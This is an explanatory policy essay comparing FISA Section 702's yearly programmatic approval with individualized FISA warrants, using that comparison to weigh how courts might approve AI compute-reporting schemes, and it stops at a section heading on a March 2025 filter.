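# Approving compute reporting: programmatic certification compared with individualized warrants

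## Two ways for a judge to approve data collection, and what compute reporting collects

A compute-reporting scheme requires AI developers, data centers or cloud providers (companies that rent out computers over the internet) to tell a government about large uses or holdings of computing power. Training the most capable AI systems takes a lot of computing power, so a very large user may well be building a system officials would want to know about early. The reports also give the government facts about named companies, some of them commercially valuable. This raises the question of who outside the agency seeking the reports should have to approve the collection first.

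Suppose an agency wants every cloud provider to report each customer whose computing use passes a set amount. A judge could review the scheme once and approve its rules for all providers and customers. Or the judge could require the agency to apply separately for each customer's records and give a reason for wanting them. Both arrangements have been in use under American surveillance law for years, though Congress wrote neither with computing in mind.

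### What a compute report contains

Computing power, or compute, can be measured as a total or a rate. The total is the number of arithmetic steps in a job, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the rate is the number of operations a group of machines can perform per second. A threshold is the amount above which a report is due. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines it as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Two well-known values are 10²⁶ FLOP, from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked), and 10²⁵ FLOP, from the European Union's AI Act. The executive order also used a rate. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order covered providers hosting clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast networking. A cluster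 running continuously at that rate would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

A cloud provider has to estimate a customer's total compute. It multiplies together the number of chips, their rated speed, the length of time the customer had them, and the fraction of the rated speed that the customer's software achieved. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed on average, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the European threshold and under the American one. The provider knows the number of chips and days from its own billing. It may not know the 40%, in which case it has to assume a figure or ask the customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the existing rules all rely on self-reported figures, and that nobody has tested how accurate or complete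 such reports are when someone is trying to evade the rules.

A fixed threshold also covers more users each year because, according to the same paper, the training compute of frontier systems doubles roughly every six months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the threshold over time so that it keeps affecting only a small number of systems. If a judge approves a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP once, the group of covered users (the people and companies within the reporting duty) can grow several times over without any change to the rule.

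A typical compute report would state who the customer is, how much compute the customer used, when, and where the machines were. It might also state what the computing was for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes notice to the government before a frontier training run begins, so a report can cover planned computing as well as past use.

Identifying who is using the compute is harder than it looks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes know-your-customer rules like those in banking, under which providers would verify customers, log their usage against a verified identity, and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone unverified. A customer can still hide behind a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend searching corporate filings for concealed owners, but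 they rate even this enhanced check as only moderately effective. Confirming where the chips are is also difficult. They describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled inspectors with non-working replica servers carrying the right serial-number stickers.

The contested item in compute reporting is the customer's purpose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats identity verification, compute accounting and workload classification (working out what kind of job a customer is running) as separate technical tasks, and a provider could do the accounting without the classification. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) distinguishes checking a customer's identity from monitoring the content of its activity and from monitoring patterns in its compute use. According to that paper, monitoring content on the necessary scale would probably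 not be legally or commercially viable, and patterns of use might not make misuse stand out. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a cheaper option, comparing the customer's declared purpose with its known line of business, but rate its effectiveness as low.

Even the plain version of the report can compromise privacy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that required reports on cloud customers could expose individuals' legitimately private activity or companies' trade secrets. A rival could infer from a sudden jump in a firm's usage that a new model is on the way. Still, a report of identity, quantity, dates and location is close to an itemized bill, whereas a provider that has to establish what the compute is for may end up looking at the customer's work. An approver should probably treat reporting with and without purpose as different schemes, even where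 the threshold is the same.

### The individualized warrant, step by step

An individualized warrant is an order in which a judge finds grounds against a named or described target before the government obtains the data. Traditional orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which cover electronic surveillance (Title I) and physical searches (Title III), are a demanding example. The government applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), whose eleven federal district judges work in secret and normally hear only the government's side.

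The process begins with a federal officer's sworn application. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the officer must identify or describe a specific target and explain why they believe the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The officer must also explain why they believe that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each of the "facilities or places" the surveillance is aimed at, such as a phone number. The application also describes the information sought, lists earlier applications about the same people or facilities, and proposes minimization procedures, which are rules that limit how the agency keeps, uses and shares what it collects. A senior official must certify that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain the information, and the Attorney General must approve the application.

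Congress added to this list in 2024. The officer must now include known information that might weaken the case. If the target is a U.S. person (broadly, a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company), the officer must also summarize the investigative techniques already tried.

The judge then decides whether the sworn facts amount to probable cause for both beliefs. Probable cause is the factual showing US law ordinarily requires for a warrant, and it falls well short of proof. The U.S. Code bars a judge from treating a U.S. person as a foreign agent solely because of activity that the First Amendment protects. The judge also checks that the minimization procedures meet the statutory definition. The judge reviews the senior official's certification only for clear error, and only when the target is a U.S. person, so even here the court relies largely on the executive's word for some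 things.

If the judge is satisfied, the order specifies the target, the known facilities, the type of information, the means of surveillance and the period. To allow for targets who keep changing phones, the judge can issue an order before the government knows which facilities it will need. The government must then tell the court about each new one, normally within ten days, and give the facts that connect it to the target. A Title III search follows much the same pattern, with premises or property in place of facilities.

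Orders last up to 90 days, or up to a year when the target is a foreign power or a foreign agent who is not a U.S. person. Each renewal requires a separate application and a new finding by the court, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. To extend surveillance of a U.S. person, the government must summarize what the earlier surveillance produced or explain why it produced nothing. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance without an order but must apply for one within seven days.

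All this effort goes into a small number of people. ODNI counted 278 probable-cause orders in 2025, covering an estimated 606 targets, of whom 49 were U.S. persons. (The count includes two related provisions for Americans abroad.)

The court changes or refuses many proposed applications but few final ones. The government has to submit a proposed application at least a week before it wants a decision, and it often revises or withdraws the proposal after hearing the court's concerns. In 2025, the court received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches (Justice Department, 2026). It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full, so it changed or refused 39% at least in part. Of the final applications, 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved collection in all 250 and modified the orders in only eight. The final figures alone would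 make the court look like a rubber stamp, because they leave out the bargaining over proposals. The totals don't show whether a typical modification narrowed the target or corrected a date.

### What the January 2025 refusal stopped

One refusal is partly public. On January 28, 2025, the FISC denied an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique under Title I. The request raised new legal issues, so the court appointed an amicus curiae, an outside expert who can make arguments that the government has no reason to make. The court refused because the government had not established probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, "each of the facilities or places" under surveillance, according to ODNI (2025), which released a redacted opinion that July.

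The technique remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many facilities it would have reached or whose they were. But the published ground was a gap in the evidence about facilities, and under the statute neither a strong case against the target nor the value of the intelligence can fill that gap.

An earlier ruling shows that the word "each" required the government to have facts about every facility it listed, even under a broad definition of "facility." In March 2020 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the FISC granted an FBI application after rejecting the amici's narrow definition of the term in favor of a broad, ordinary one. She still made a separate probable-cause finding for each of three phone numbers, according to the summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. She declined to add a further test for the three numbers taken together, reasoning that the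 government could avoid it simply by filing three applications. Such a test would have been harder to pass. If each number had a 70% chance of being the target's, and the chances were independent, the chance that all three were would be only 34%. These figures are only illustrative, since courts do not put percentages on probable cause.

If that rule applied to cloud computing, a demand for "every customer above 10²⁶ FLOP" would fail. The agency could give a judge the threshold and the reasons for it, but it would have no facts about most of the customers because it would not yet know who they were.

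### Approving the program instead

In programmatic approval, the approver authorizes a whole program and its rules in one decision, without deciding on each person affected. The approver reads a description of the program's purpose and its procedures, which cover whom officials may select, what they may keep and who may see it. If these satisfy the law, officials can apply the procedures to people whose names the approver may never learn. The main American example is Section 702 of FISA, under which one yearly approval covers hundreds of thousands of foreign targets. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that the government need not show probable cause that a Section 702 target is a foreign power or its agent, or specify the facilities. An agency official makes the decision about each target.

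Legislators can move a type of surveillance from one model to the other, and may soon do so with Section 702. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Section 702 expired in June 2026 and that existing court orders keep it running only until March 17, 2027. If Congress does not renew it, the government will generally need an individual Title I order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

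### Why suspicion is the crux

An officer who applies for a warrant already suspects someone and has some facts, and the judge decides whether those facts justify collecting more. A compute-reporting scheme, by contrast, is meant to reveal large users whom nobody yet suspects and perhaps nobody has heard of. If the agency could name the customer and state the customer's usage under oath, it would already have most of the information the report was meant to provide.

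Individual approval could still be useful for compute, because officials have other leads that could support a warrant against a particular company. These include whistleblowers, press reports and the export records that Avellar and Grunewald describe, which list chip quantities and end users. Such leads are much weaker for cloud customers, since a firm that rents chips by the hour need not appear in any shipping record. If officials relied on warrants alone, they would tend to examine the companies they were already watching.

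Case volume is a weaker reason for bulk approval of compute reporting than of foreign surveillance, where no court could hold the hundreds of thousands of individual hearings needed each year. A compute threshold might cover only a small number of users, and the FISC handled 257 detailed applications in 2025, so judges could probably find time to review each user. But if the test were suspicion, they would lack evidence about each one. A judge could instead check whether a customer had crossed the threshold, but that would require the usage figures the scheme is supposed to collect.

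Under programmatic approval, a size threshold determines who is affected, as suspicion does in a warrant, and no one is accused of anything. Some will find that reassuring, since a neutral rule leaves officials less room to single out a company they dislike. But if the threshold is set too low, the rule will collect records from many innocent users, and no individual hearing will reveal the mistake. It therefore matters a great deal how well the approver examines the rule.

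### Five questions to ask of any approval

A judge's approval can involve very different amounts of oversight. This section uses five questions to compare kinds of approval, starting with the traditional FISA order.

1. What does the government put before the approver? For a traditional order it is sworn facts about one target and each facility, including facts that cut against the application. Approvers of whole programs may see only rules and a statement of purpose, or they may also see how officials applied the rules last year.
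2. What test does the approver apply? Probable cause is a test of facts about a person. Other tests ask whether a program is necessary and proportionate, or simply whether the paperwork contains everything the statute lists. An approver can apply the last of these with great care and still protect nobody.
3. Who chooses the people affected? Under Title I the FBI or another agency proposes the target, but nothing happens (emergencies aside) until a judge agrees about that target. In a compute-reporting scheme the choice would lie with whoever sets the threshold and whoever measures usage against it, and the second of these may be a private cloud provider.
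4. Who approves later searches of the data? Surveillance lawyers call such a search a query. A traditional order sends the agency back to its minimization procedures, with no second hearing for each query. This is easier to accept when all the data come from a target on whom a judge has already ruled. It is harder to accept for a database of compute reports, where an official could look up any company's history without a judge ever having considered that company.
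5. What can the approver do when officials break the rules? A judge who issued a Title I order may review how the agency acquired, kept and shared information about U.S. persons. ODNI adds that the FISC can end, change or limit the government's authority and can demand a plan to fix the problem. If the Attorney General starts emergency surveillance and the court then refuses an order, the government may not use the results as evidence in any proceeding. These are strong powers on paper. They depend on the court finding out, and the FISC learns of violations mostly from the government's own reports of the incidents it has identified.

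## Section 702: how one yearly approval covers hundreds of thousands of targets

Section 702 authorizes American intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States, with compulsory help from American phone, internet and cloud companies. Congress added it to FISA in 2008. It grew out of a secret program that President George W. Bush ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001, without seeking the FISA court's approval. From 2004, Justice Department lawyers tried to fit parts of that program into FISA. Donohue (2021) explains in *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* that the fit was poor because Congress had designed the statute for surveillance of particular targets. The 2008 law let the agencies choose foreign targets and left the court to approve the rules for choosing them.

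The renewal of March 2025 is the latest yearly renewal that the public can read, and it shows the process from start to finish.

### What the government files

The Justice Department filed three certifications on January 17, 2025, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). A certification is a sworn document in which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence set out the kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect over the next year and the procedures for collecting it. The three certifications covered foreign governments, international terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A fourth, on drug trafficking, went through the court separately.

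In each certification, the two officials swear to statements that Congress prescribed, including that obtaining foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the collection and that the collection complies with the statute's prohibitions. Under those prohibitions, the agencies may not intentionally target anyone they know to be in the United States, or a U.S. person anywhere. They may not target a foreigner abroad as a pretext for reaching a particular person in the United States. They also may not intentionally collect messages they know to be entirely domestic, or messages that only mention a target.

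All three certifications came with the same ten sets of procedures. Targeting procedures govern how the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, the only agencies that do the collecting, choose whose communications to collect. Minimization and querying procedures apply to those two agencies and to the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which receive some of the results. The querying procedures set the conditions for searching data that an agency already holds.

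The heads of the four agencies added affidavits. Two of the certifications also had an exhibit identifying targeted individuals and entities, so the judge sees some names. But Section 702 doesn't require the judge to rule on any of them, and analysts keep choosing phone numbers and email accounts to target all year after the judge has finished.

### What the court checks

The court took the full 60 days it had to rule. Four days after the filing, it appointed two outside lawyers as amici curiae, and it told them and the government which questions to address.

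The judge's check of the certifications themselves was close to clerical. Congress listed what a certification must contain, and the judge confirmed that each item was there, including the sworn statements. In this part of the opinion, the judge did not assess whether those statements were true.

The procedures must meet a more substantial test. Targeting procedures must be "reasonably designed" to limit collection to people the agencies reasonably believe are outside the United States, and to prevent the intentional collection of purely domestic messages. Minimization procedures must limit what the agencies acquire, keep and share about U.S. persons, as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. Querying procedures must include a technical way to record every search term that concerns a U.S. person.

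The court must also decide whether the procedures satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. In its view, the amendment does not protect foreigners abroad, but it does protect Americans whose messages are collected because they communicated with a target. The court holds that no warrant is needed because of an exception for foreign intelligence. It then weighs the intrusion on those Americans against the government's interest in the intelligence. It does this for the program as a whole and does not require each search for an American's messages to satisfy the amendment separately.

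Because the judge doesn't rule on individual targets, the court reasons about classes of targets. Congress had added international drug trafficking to the legal definition of foreign intelligence in 2024, and the court wanted to know how far the new wording reached. It was also concerned that the agencies' procedures did not spell out a rule that protects Americans. Under that rule, information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to protecting the country, but information about a U.S. person must be necessary for that purpose. The court still accepted the procedures for the three renewals because every target there had to be a likely source of information on a foreign government, a terrorist group or certain other specified activities, which made the collection less likely to bring in irrelevant material about Americans. A month earlier the court had refused similar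 wording for the drug certification, whose targets could include minor figures in the trade. A judge can therefore find the same rules lawful for one class of targets and unlawful for a broader one without knowing who the targets are.

The court considers how an agency applies its procedures as well as what they say. In 2019, the FISC's appeals court accepted that an agency's record under its old procedures can help show whether the new ones are lawful. In its 2025 opinion, the FISC therefore reviewed audits of 19,364 FBI searches, along with other compliance reports, before finding that the procedures "as likely to be implemented" were lawful.

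If a certification or its procedures fail review, the court must order the government to choose between correcting the defect within 30 days and stopping (or not beginning) collection under that certification. In March 2025 the court approved all three certifications but attached 18 continuing requirements, most of them for reports on matters it wanted to follow.

### From the approval to a target

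Once the court has approved a certification, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can send written directives ordering companies to help. A company that objects can challenge its directive before the FISC. The Congressional Research Service explains that if a company refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold the company in contempt.

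Congress widened the range of companies covered in 2024. According to ODNI, the definition now includes any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with a few exceptions, such as homes and restaurants. As written, that could include a data center that only houses other firms' servers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) relays the government's assurance that it has used the wider definition sparingly. The board is a federal watchdog, and its staff wrote this report without a vote by a quorum of members.

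Suppose an NSA analyst wants the emails of an official in a foreign ministry. The analyst has to tie the request to the government's list of intelligence priorities. They must then judge, from facts about this particular person, that the official is a foreigner outside the United States and is likely to have, receive or send intelligence on one of the approved subjects. They must also record the basis for that judgment. NSA then "tasks" a selector (an identifier such as an email address or phone number), and collection begins. Analysts later check what it collects and drop the selector if it yields no foreign intelligence. The Justice Department reviews every tasking decision after the fact.

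The test differs from probable cause in what must be shown, as well as in how strict it is. A Title I target has to be a foreign power or its agent, but under Section 702 it is enough that the target probably has useful information. A hotel manager who handles a ministry's bookings might qualify under that wording without working for any government or doing anything wrong.

ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, or about 577 for each of the 606 targets under individual orders. The court issued only three Section 702 orders that year. It refused the drug certification in February, granted the renewal in March, and approved the drug certification in April after the government had amended the procedures.

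The estimated number of targets could overstate or understate the number of people. ODNI counts each selector as a separate target until it learns that one person uses several, which raises the estimate. But one target can be a group or organization with many members.

The number of targets rose by about 58,000, or 20%, from 2024 to 2025. The yearly approvals cover subjects and procedures, so the agencies didn't have to justify each additional target to a judge.

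### Why officials say this is not bulk collection

ODNI states that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board took the same view in its 2014 and 2023 reports. Their reason is that the agencies select each target individually. Bulk collection here means taking everyone's records of some kind and searching for the interesting ones later. An NSA analyst using Section 702 needs a particular selector and a written reason for it. In 2014 the board unanimously added that the program would be a relatively poor tool for suppressing domestic dissent, because the agencies cannot use it to monitor any American comprehensively.

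That description of the method is fair, but an agency employee selects each target, and another part of the executive branch does the later review.

The argument also concerns only the targets. The agencies collect messages from people who correspond with them, including Americans, and can then search the collection for a particular American. The FBI used 7,413 search terms associated with U.S. persons in the year to November 2025. An agent normally needs a written justification and the approval of a supervisor or an FBI attorney for such a search, but no warrant. (The FBI holds data from only about 3% of Section 702 targets.)

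A compute-reporting scheme could not use the same defense, because a fixed threshold would select the covered users and no official would record a reason for each. By the standard that ODNI and the board apply, such a scheme would be closer to bulk collection than Section 702 is. However, records of computing use are usually much less private than email.

### Is the court still a neutral magistrate?

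American lawyers describe the judge who issues a warrant as a neutral magistrate, someone outside the investigation who decides whether the facts justify a search. Critics of Section 702 argue that the FISC no longer does that job when it approves a program.

The court's history gives them some support. By Donohue's account, the FISC essentially just granted warrants from 1978 to 2001, issuing more than 14,000 orders but only one public opinion. It now monitors whole programs, decides how old statutory language applies to new technology, and writes opinions that government lawyers and other judges cite as precedent. It also has to deal with an executive branch that sometimes omits critical information or misstates the facts. Donohue concludes that Congress did not envision this role for the court in 1978.

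Part of the objection concerns the judge's role. A judge considering a warrant decides a concrete question about one target. Approving a year of rules for targets nobody has chosen yet is more like a regulator's work, and legal training doesn't obviously equip a judge to do it well. A judge who has approved a program several times may also find it awkward to declare it unlawful.

The hearing is also secret and one-sided, which is a weakness in any warrant case but has larger consequences for a program. If a judge wrongly approves one Title I application, the error affects that target and the people they talk to, whereas misunderstanding a targeting rule can affect every target that analysts choose under it.

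Defenders can point out that judges hear ordinary warrant applications without the suspect too, since a suspect who knew about the search would hide the evidence. A later trial normally makes up for this by letting the defendant contest the search. Three federal appeals courts have considered such challenges to Section 702, and all three decided that the government does not need a warrant for the Americans' messages it collects incidentally, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. But very few people get the chance to bring one. ODNI counted only six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it intended to use certain FISA information.

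The amici are supposed to supply some of the missing opposition. Since 2024 the court has had to appoint at least one for each yearly certification, and the government must respond to their arguments. In the March 2025 case they offered little opposition. They found no statutory or constitutional problem with the revised wording, and they acknowledged that the procedures were lawful under the court's own precedents. They may have been right, because little had changed since the previous approval. The same two lawyers took part in the drug case, which the government initially lost. Still, amici don't represent any target, and the court they argue before appoints them.

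Yearly renewal is another safeguard, because a judge who missed something can catch it next time. The March 2025 ruling was the fourth since April 2024 in which the court reviewed Section 702 procedures under the Fourth Amendment. Repetition can also make the review less thorough. The targeting procedures in that ruling were identical to ones the court had approved the previous September, and the judge decided in one paragraph that they met the main statutory test.

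The FISC's review of how the program operates answers more of the objection than either of these. The court receives compliance reports throughout the year and can demand explanations, whereas a magistrate who signs a search warrant seldom learns how the police behaved across thousands of searches. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that the court has often required the government to amend its procedures or supply more information. The board also finds that NSA followed its targeting procedures at least 99.82% of the time from 2021 to 2024. That figure comes from assessments by ODNI and the Justice Department, so the executive branch was assessing its own compliance.

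Secrecy has eased somewhat. By Donohue's count, the public could read six opinions from the FISC and its appeals court in 2012 and 88 by early 2021. The government released the March 2025 opinion, with redactions, after 178 days.

All this makes a reasonable case that the court supervises the program. But a judge still doesn't decide on each target, so supervision won't satisfy someone who thinks reading a foreigner's email requires such a decision. The complaint about one-sided hearings would be easier to address for compute reporting. A cloud provider knows it is filing reports and could argue against the rules in court, whereas a Section 702 target doesn't know there is anything to object to. The provider's larger customers could also argue against the rules if the scheme were public.

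### How the approval outlived the law

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. The 2024 renewal was for two years, and after a short extension the statute lapsed on June 12, 2026. The FISC had already approved another year of collection in March, according to lawmakers, congressional aides and three unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms*. Such an approval does not extend the underlying law, as Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explained, but the March approval remained in effect after the statute lapsed.

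The reason is a transition clause, which keeps any order, authorization or directive in force until its own expiry date. Companies must still obey their directives and still have legal protection when they do, and the court keeps its oversight powers. Some commentators wondered whether companies would balk, but in 2008 the FISC ruled on a similar clause in the temporary law that preceded Section 702. It held that directives issued before that law expired were still binding and that it could still enforce them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the appeals court affirmed the ruling without addressing whether the FISC had kept its jurisdiction.

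Because the approval covers procedures and not a fixed list of people, analysts can presumably keep adding targets until it expires. A traditional FISA order that stayed in force after a repeal would cover only the target a judge had already considered. A legislature that puts an expiry date on a compute-reporting law would need to say whether approvals under the law end on the same day.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the court's March 2026 order was still unpublished in early December, and attributes the usual end date of March 17, 2027 to a calculation by the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for the order's release within 15 days, but that deadline passed in mid-May, according to *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026)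 by the campaign group Demand Progress. Congress was therefore debating renewal while the public could not read the court's latest ruling on the program, which reportedly required changes to the agencies' search tools (The American Prospect, 2026).

Renewal remains unsettled. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking for it. They have a good argument that the program is useful, because 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information from NSA, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether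 the bill would include it.

Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections, disagree about an early renewal. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew Section 702 now because he expects the next Congress to insist on a very different law. Sledge reports that Senator Mark Warner also favors an early renewal, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes one without major reforms. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from that group and 26 others opposing the use of the defense bill to renew the law.

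Reformers mainly want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would add this requirement and narrow the definition of the companies that must help. A House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged. A warrant rule would combine the two models, with one yearly approval for collection and an individual approval when officials want to look up an American.

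If Congress does nothing, the government would have trouble using Title I orders instead, both because it would need so many applications and because many current targets are probably neither foreign powers nor their agents, so no judge could approve orders against them. A lapse also might not give judges more control. Shortly before the statute expired, two senior Republican senators urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect on the same targets and, "if necessary," draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

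## Section 702: what the yearly review caught, missed and changed

The FISC's record on Section 702 only partly supports the common complaint that programmatic approval is merely procedural, meaning that the judge compares documents with a statute and never learns what the agencies do. Since 2011 the court has found serious faults in the program at least five times, and its objections have changed what the agencies collect, keep and search. But it also approved the program year after year while some of those faults continued, because nobody had told it about them.

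### 2011: whole transactions instead of single messages

From 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved "upstream" collection, in which NSA takes internet traffic from the networks that carry it instead of asking an email company for the contents of an account. The judges thought NSA was acquiring individual messages connected with a target's selector. On May 2, 2011, the government sent the court a letter it called a clarification. According to the court's account that October, the letter was the first disclosure that NSA was acquiring entire internet transactions. A transaction is a set of data that travels together, such as when someone opens a webmail inbox, and most of the messages in it may have nothing to do with the target.

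NSA then reviewed a sample by hand. According to emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures*, a blogger's timeline of the opinion, about 90% of the sampled transactions held a single message. That implied roughly 11.9 million single-message transactions in six months, of which about 23,000, or 0.2%, were wholly domestic. Of the 5,081 sampled transactions that bundled several messages, more than half (2,668) came from the internet activity of someone who was not the target and was probably abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later put the yearly total at tens of thousands of transactions containing at least one wholly domestic message. NSA was probably also acquiring tens of thousands more with messages to or from Americans, or people in the United States, who were not targets.

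On October 3, 2011, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court held that the minimization procedures for this collection violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It still approved most of the program and let NSA continue the disputed part for 30 days while the agency worked on a remedy. The amended procedures, which took effect on October 31, still allowed NSA to acquire bundles. But as the court explained in 2012, NSA had to restrict access to the transactions most likely to contain domestic messages, and a specially trained analyst had to check each one before moving it to the general databases. NSA also promised not to search upstream data for Americans. The court accepted the remedy on November 30.

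The court therefore obtained the correction seven months after the letter, but it had spent about three years approving a program it misunderstood. Individual warrants might not have prevented this, because the fault lay in how the equipment collected traffic, and a judge who carefully examined the evidence against one target could have missed it just as easily.

### 2016 and 2017: the end of "abouts" collection

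NSA violated the ban on searching upstream data for information about Americans. The government filed its yearly certifications on September 26, 2016, and four weeks later told the court of "significant noncompliance" with the ban. An inspector general had reviewed searches about Americans abroad whom the agencies were already targeting under other parts of FISA, and found violations in every period studied, according to Lawfare. At a hearing on October 26, the court rebuked the government for an institutional "lack of candor." The court redacted the number of improper searches from its public opinion.

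The court did not approve the certifications as filed. On March 30, 2017, the government submitted amendments that ended "abouts" collection, in which NSA acquired messages that merely mentioned a target's selector. For example, NSA could collect an email between two people in Ohio because it contained a foreign target's email address. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the new procedures also required NSA to delete the vast majority of the upstream messages it already held, including messages to and from lawful targets. Judge Collyer approved the amended program on April 26, six months after the disclosure.

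This episode is the best evidence that the court's review is more than procedural. NSA ended an entire type of collection and lost a large store of data it had wanted to keep. The government proposed ending abouts collection only after a judge had withheld her approval for months, though the court never formally ordered it. Congress banned the practice outright in 2024, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that it has not resumed.

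The court took longer to find the problem than to fix it. The ban dated from 2011, so analysts may have been breaking it for up to five years. During that time, the court renewed the program on the assumption that they were following it.

### 2018 to 2021: the FBI's searches

Since January 2018, the statute has required a record of search terms about U.S. persons. The FBI proposed to keep one record of all its searches, without marking which were about U.S. persons. In October 2018 the FISC ruled that this did not satisfy the statute. It also found that the FBI's procedures fell short of the minimization requirements and the Fourth Amendment, partly because agents had run large numbers of unjustified searches and did not have to write down their reasons.

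*FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article, gives two examples from 2017. In March, the FBI ran more than 70,000 searches connected with security reviews of people who needed access to its buildings. On one day in December, it searched for 6,800 Social Security numbers. Searches had to be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, and few searches for building contractors would meet that standard.

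The government appealed, which it had not done in 2011. In July 2019 the appeals court agreed with the FISC about the records and did not decide the constitutional question. The FBI then agreed to mark its searches about Americans and to write a justification before reading any contents those searches returned. The FISC approved these changes in September 2019, almost eleven months after its ruling and about seventeen months after the government filed the original procedures. The public learned of the dispute on October 8, when ODNI declassified the opinions, as Lawfare reported.

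Unlike the faults of 2011 and 2016, the missing records were apparent from the filing itself. Improper searches still continued after the procedures were corrected. The encyclopedia article puts the worst period between late 2020 and early 2021, when FBI analysts ran more than 278,000 searches that the Justice Department judged improper. By comparison, ODNI reported as many as 3.4 million FBI searches of Americans' data in 2021, according to Common Dreams. One investigation into hacking of critical infrastructure accounted for more than half of those.

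In mid-2021 the FBI changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. Previously, the system included that data by default whenever an agent had access to it. Searches then fell steeply. Other reforms came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the new default. But the change may well have mattered more than the wording of the procedures, which the court had spent a year and a half on.

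### What the compliance figures count

Officials and supporters of Section 702 say the FBI has since fixed its problems. Their main evidence comes from a 2026 staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board had a quorum when it approved starting the project in December 2024, but no quorum voted on the report, which lists only one board member, Beth Williams. The report is best read as the work of knowledgeable staff with access to classified material, not as a bipartisan verdict.

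| Measure | Figure | Period | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA compliance with targeting procedures | at least 99.82% | 2021–2024 | ODNI and the Justice Department did the assessing |
| FBI compliance with targeting procedures | at least 99.96% | 2021–2024 | the same |
| FBI searches about Americans that followed the rules | 98.5% | April–November 2024 | covers only searches the FBI logged |
| FBI searches about Americans | 57,094, falling to 7,413 | 2023 to 2025 | covers only searches the FBI logged |

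The targeting figures are impressive, and nobody has produced evidence that they are badly wrong. At the maximum implied error rate, NSA would have made about 630 mistakes across its 349,823 targets in 2025. But the figures measure only whether analysts followed the targeting rules, not whether the rules are strict enough or how many Americans' messages NSA collected through correctly chosen targets.

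The staff credit the 87% fall in searches partly to the 2024 reforms, which require approval before an FBI search about an American and two audits after it. The government also cited paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment for an honest mistake, among other reasons. If agents are skipping searches they ought to run, some of the decline is undesirable. The staff also found no reported cases since the reforms in which agents improperly searched only for evidence of ordinary crimes.

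The total rose 34% from 2024 to 2025, The American Prospect reported. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 to 839. Searches for evidence that might help a criminal defendant, which prosecutors must hand over, rose from 17 in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and 1,083 in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center suspects that agents are using this category as cover for other searches, but the public data are also consistent with prosecutors becoming more careful.

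A bigger difficulty is that all these percentages depend on what the FBI counts as a search.

### March 2025: a filter that nobody logged

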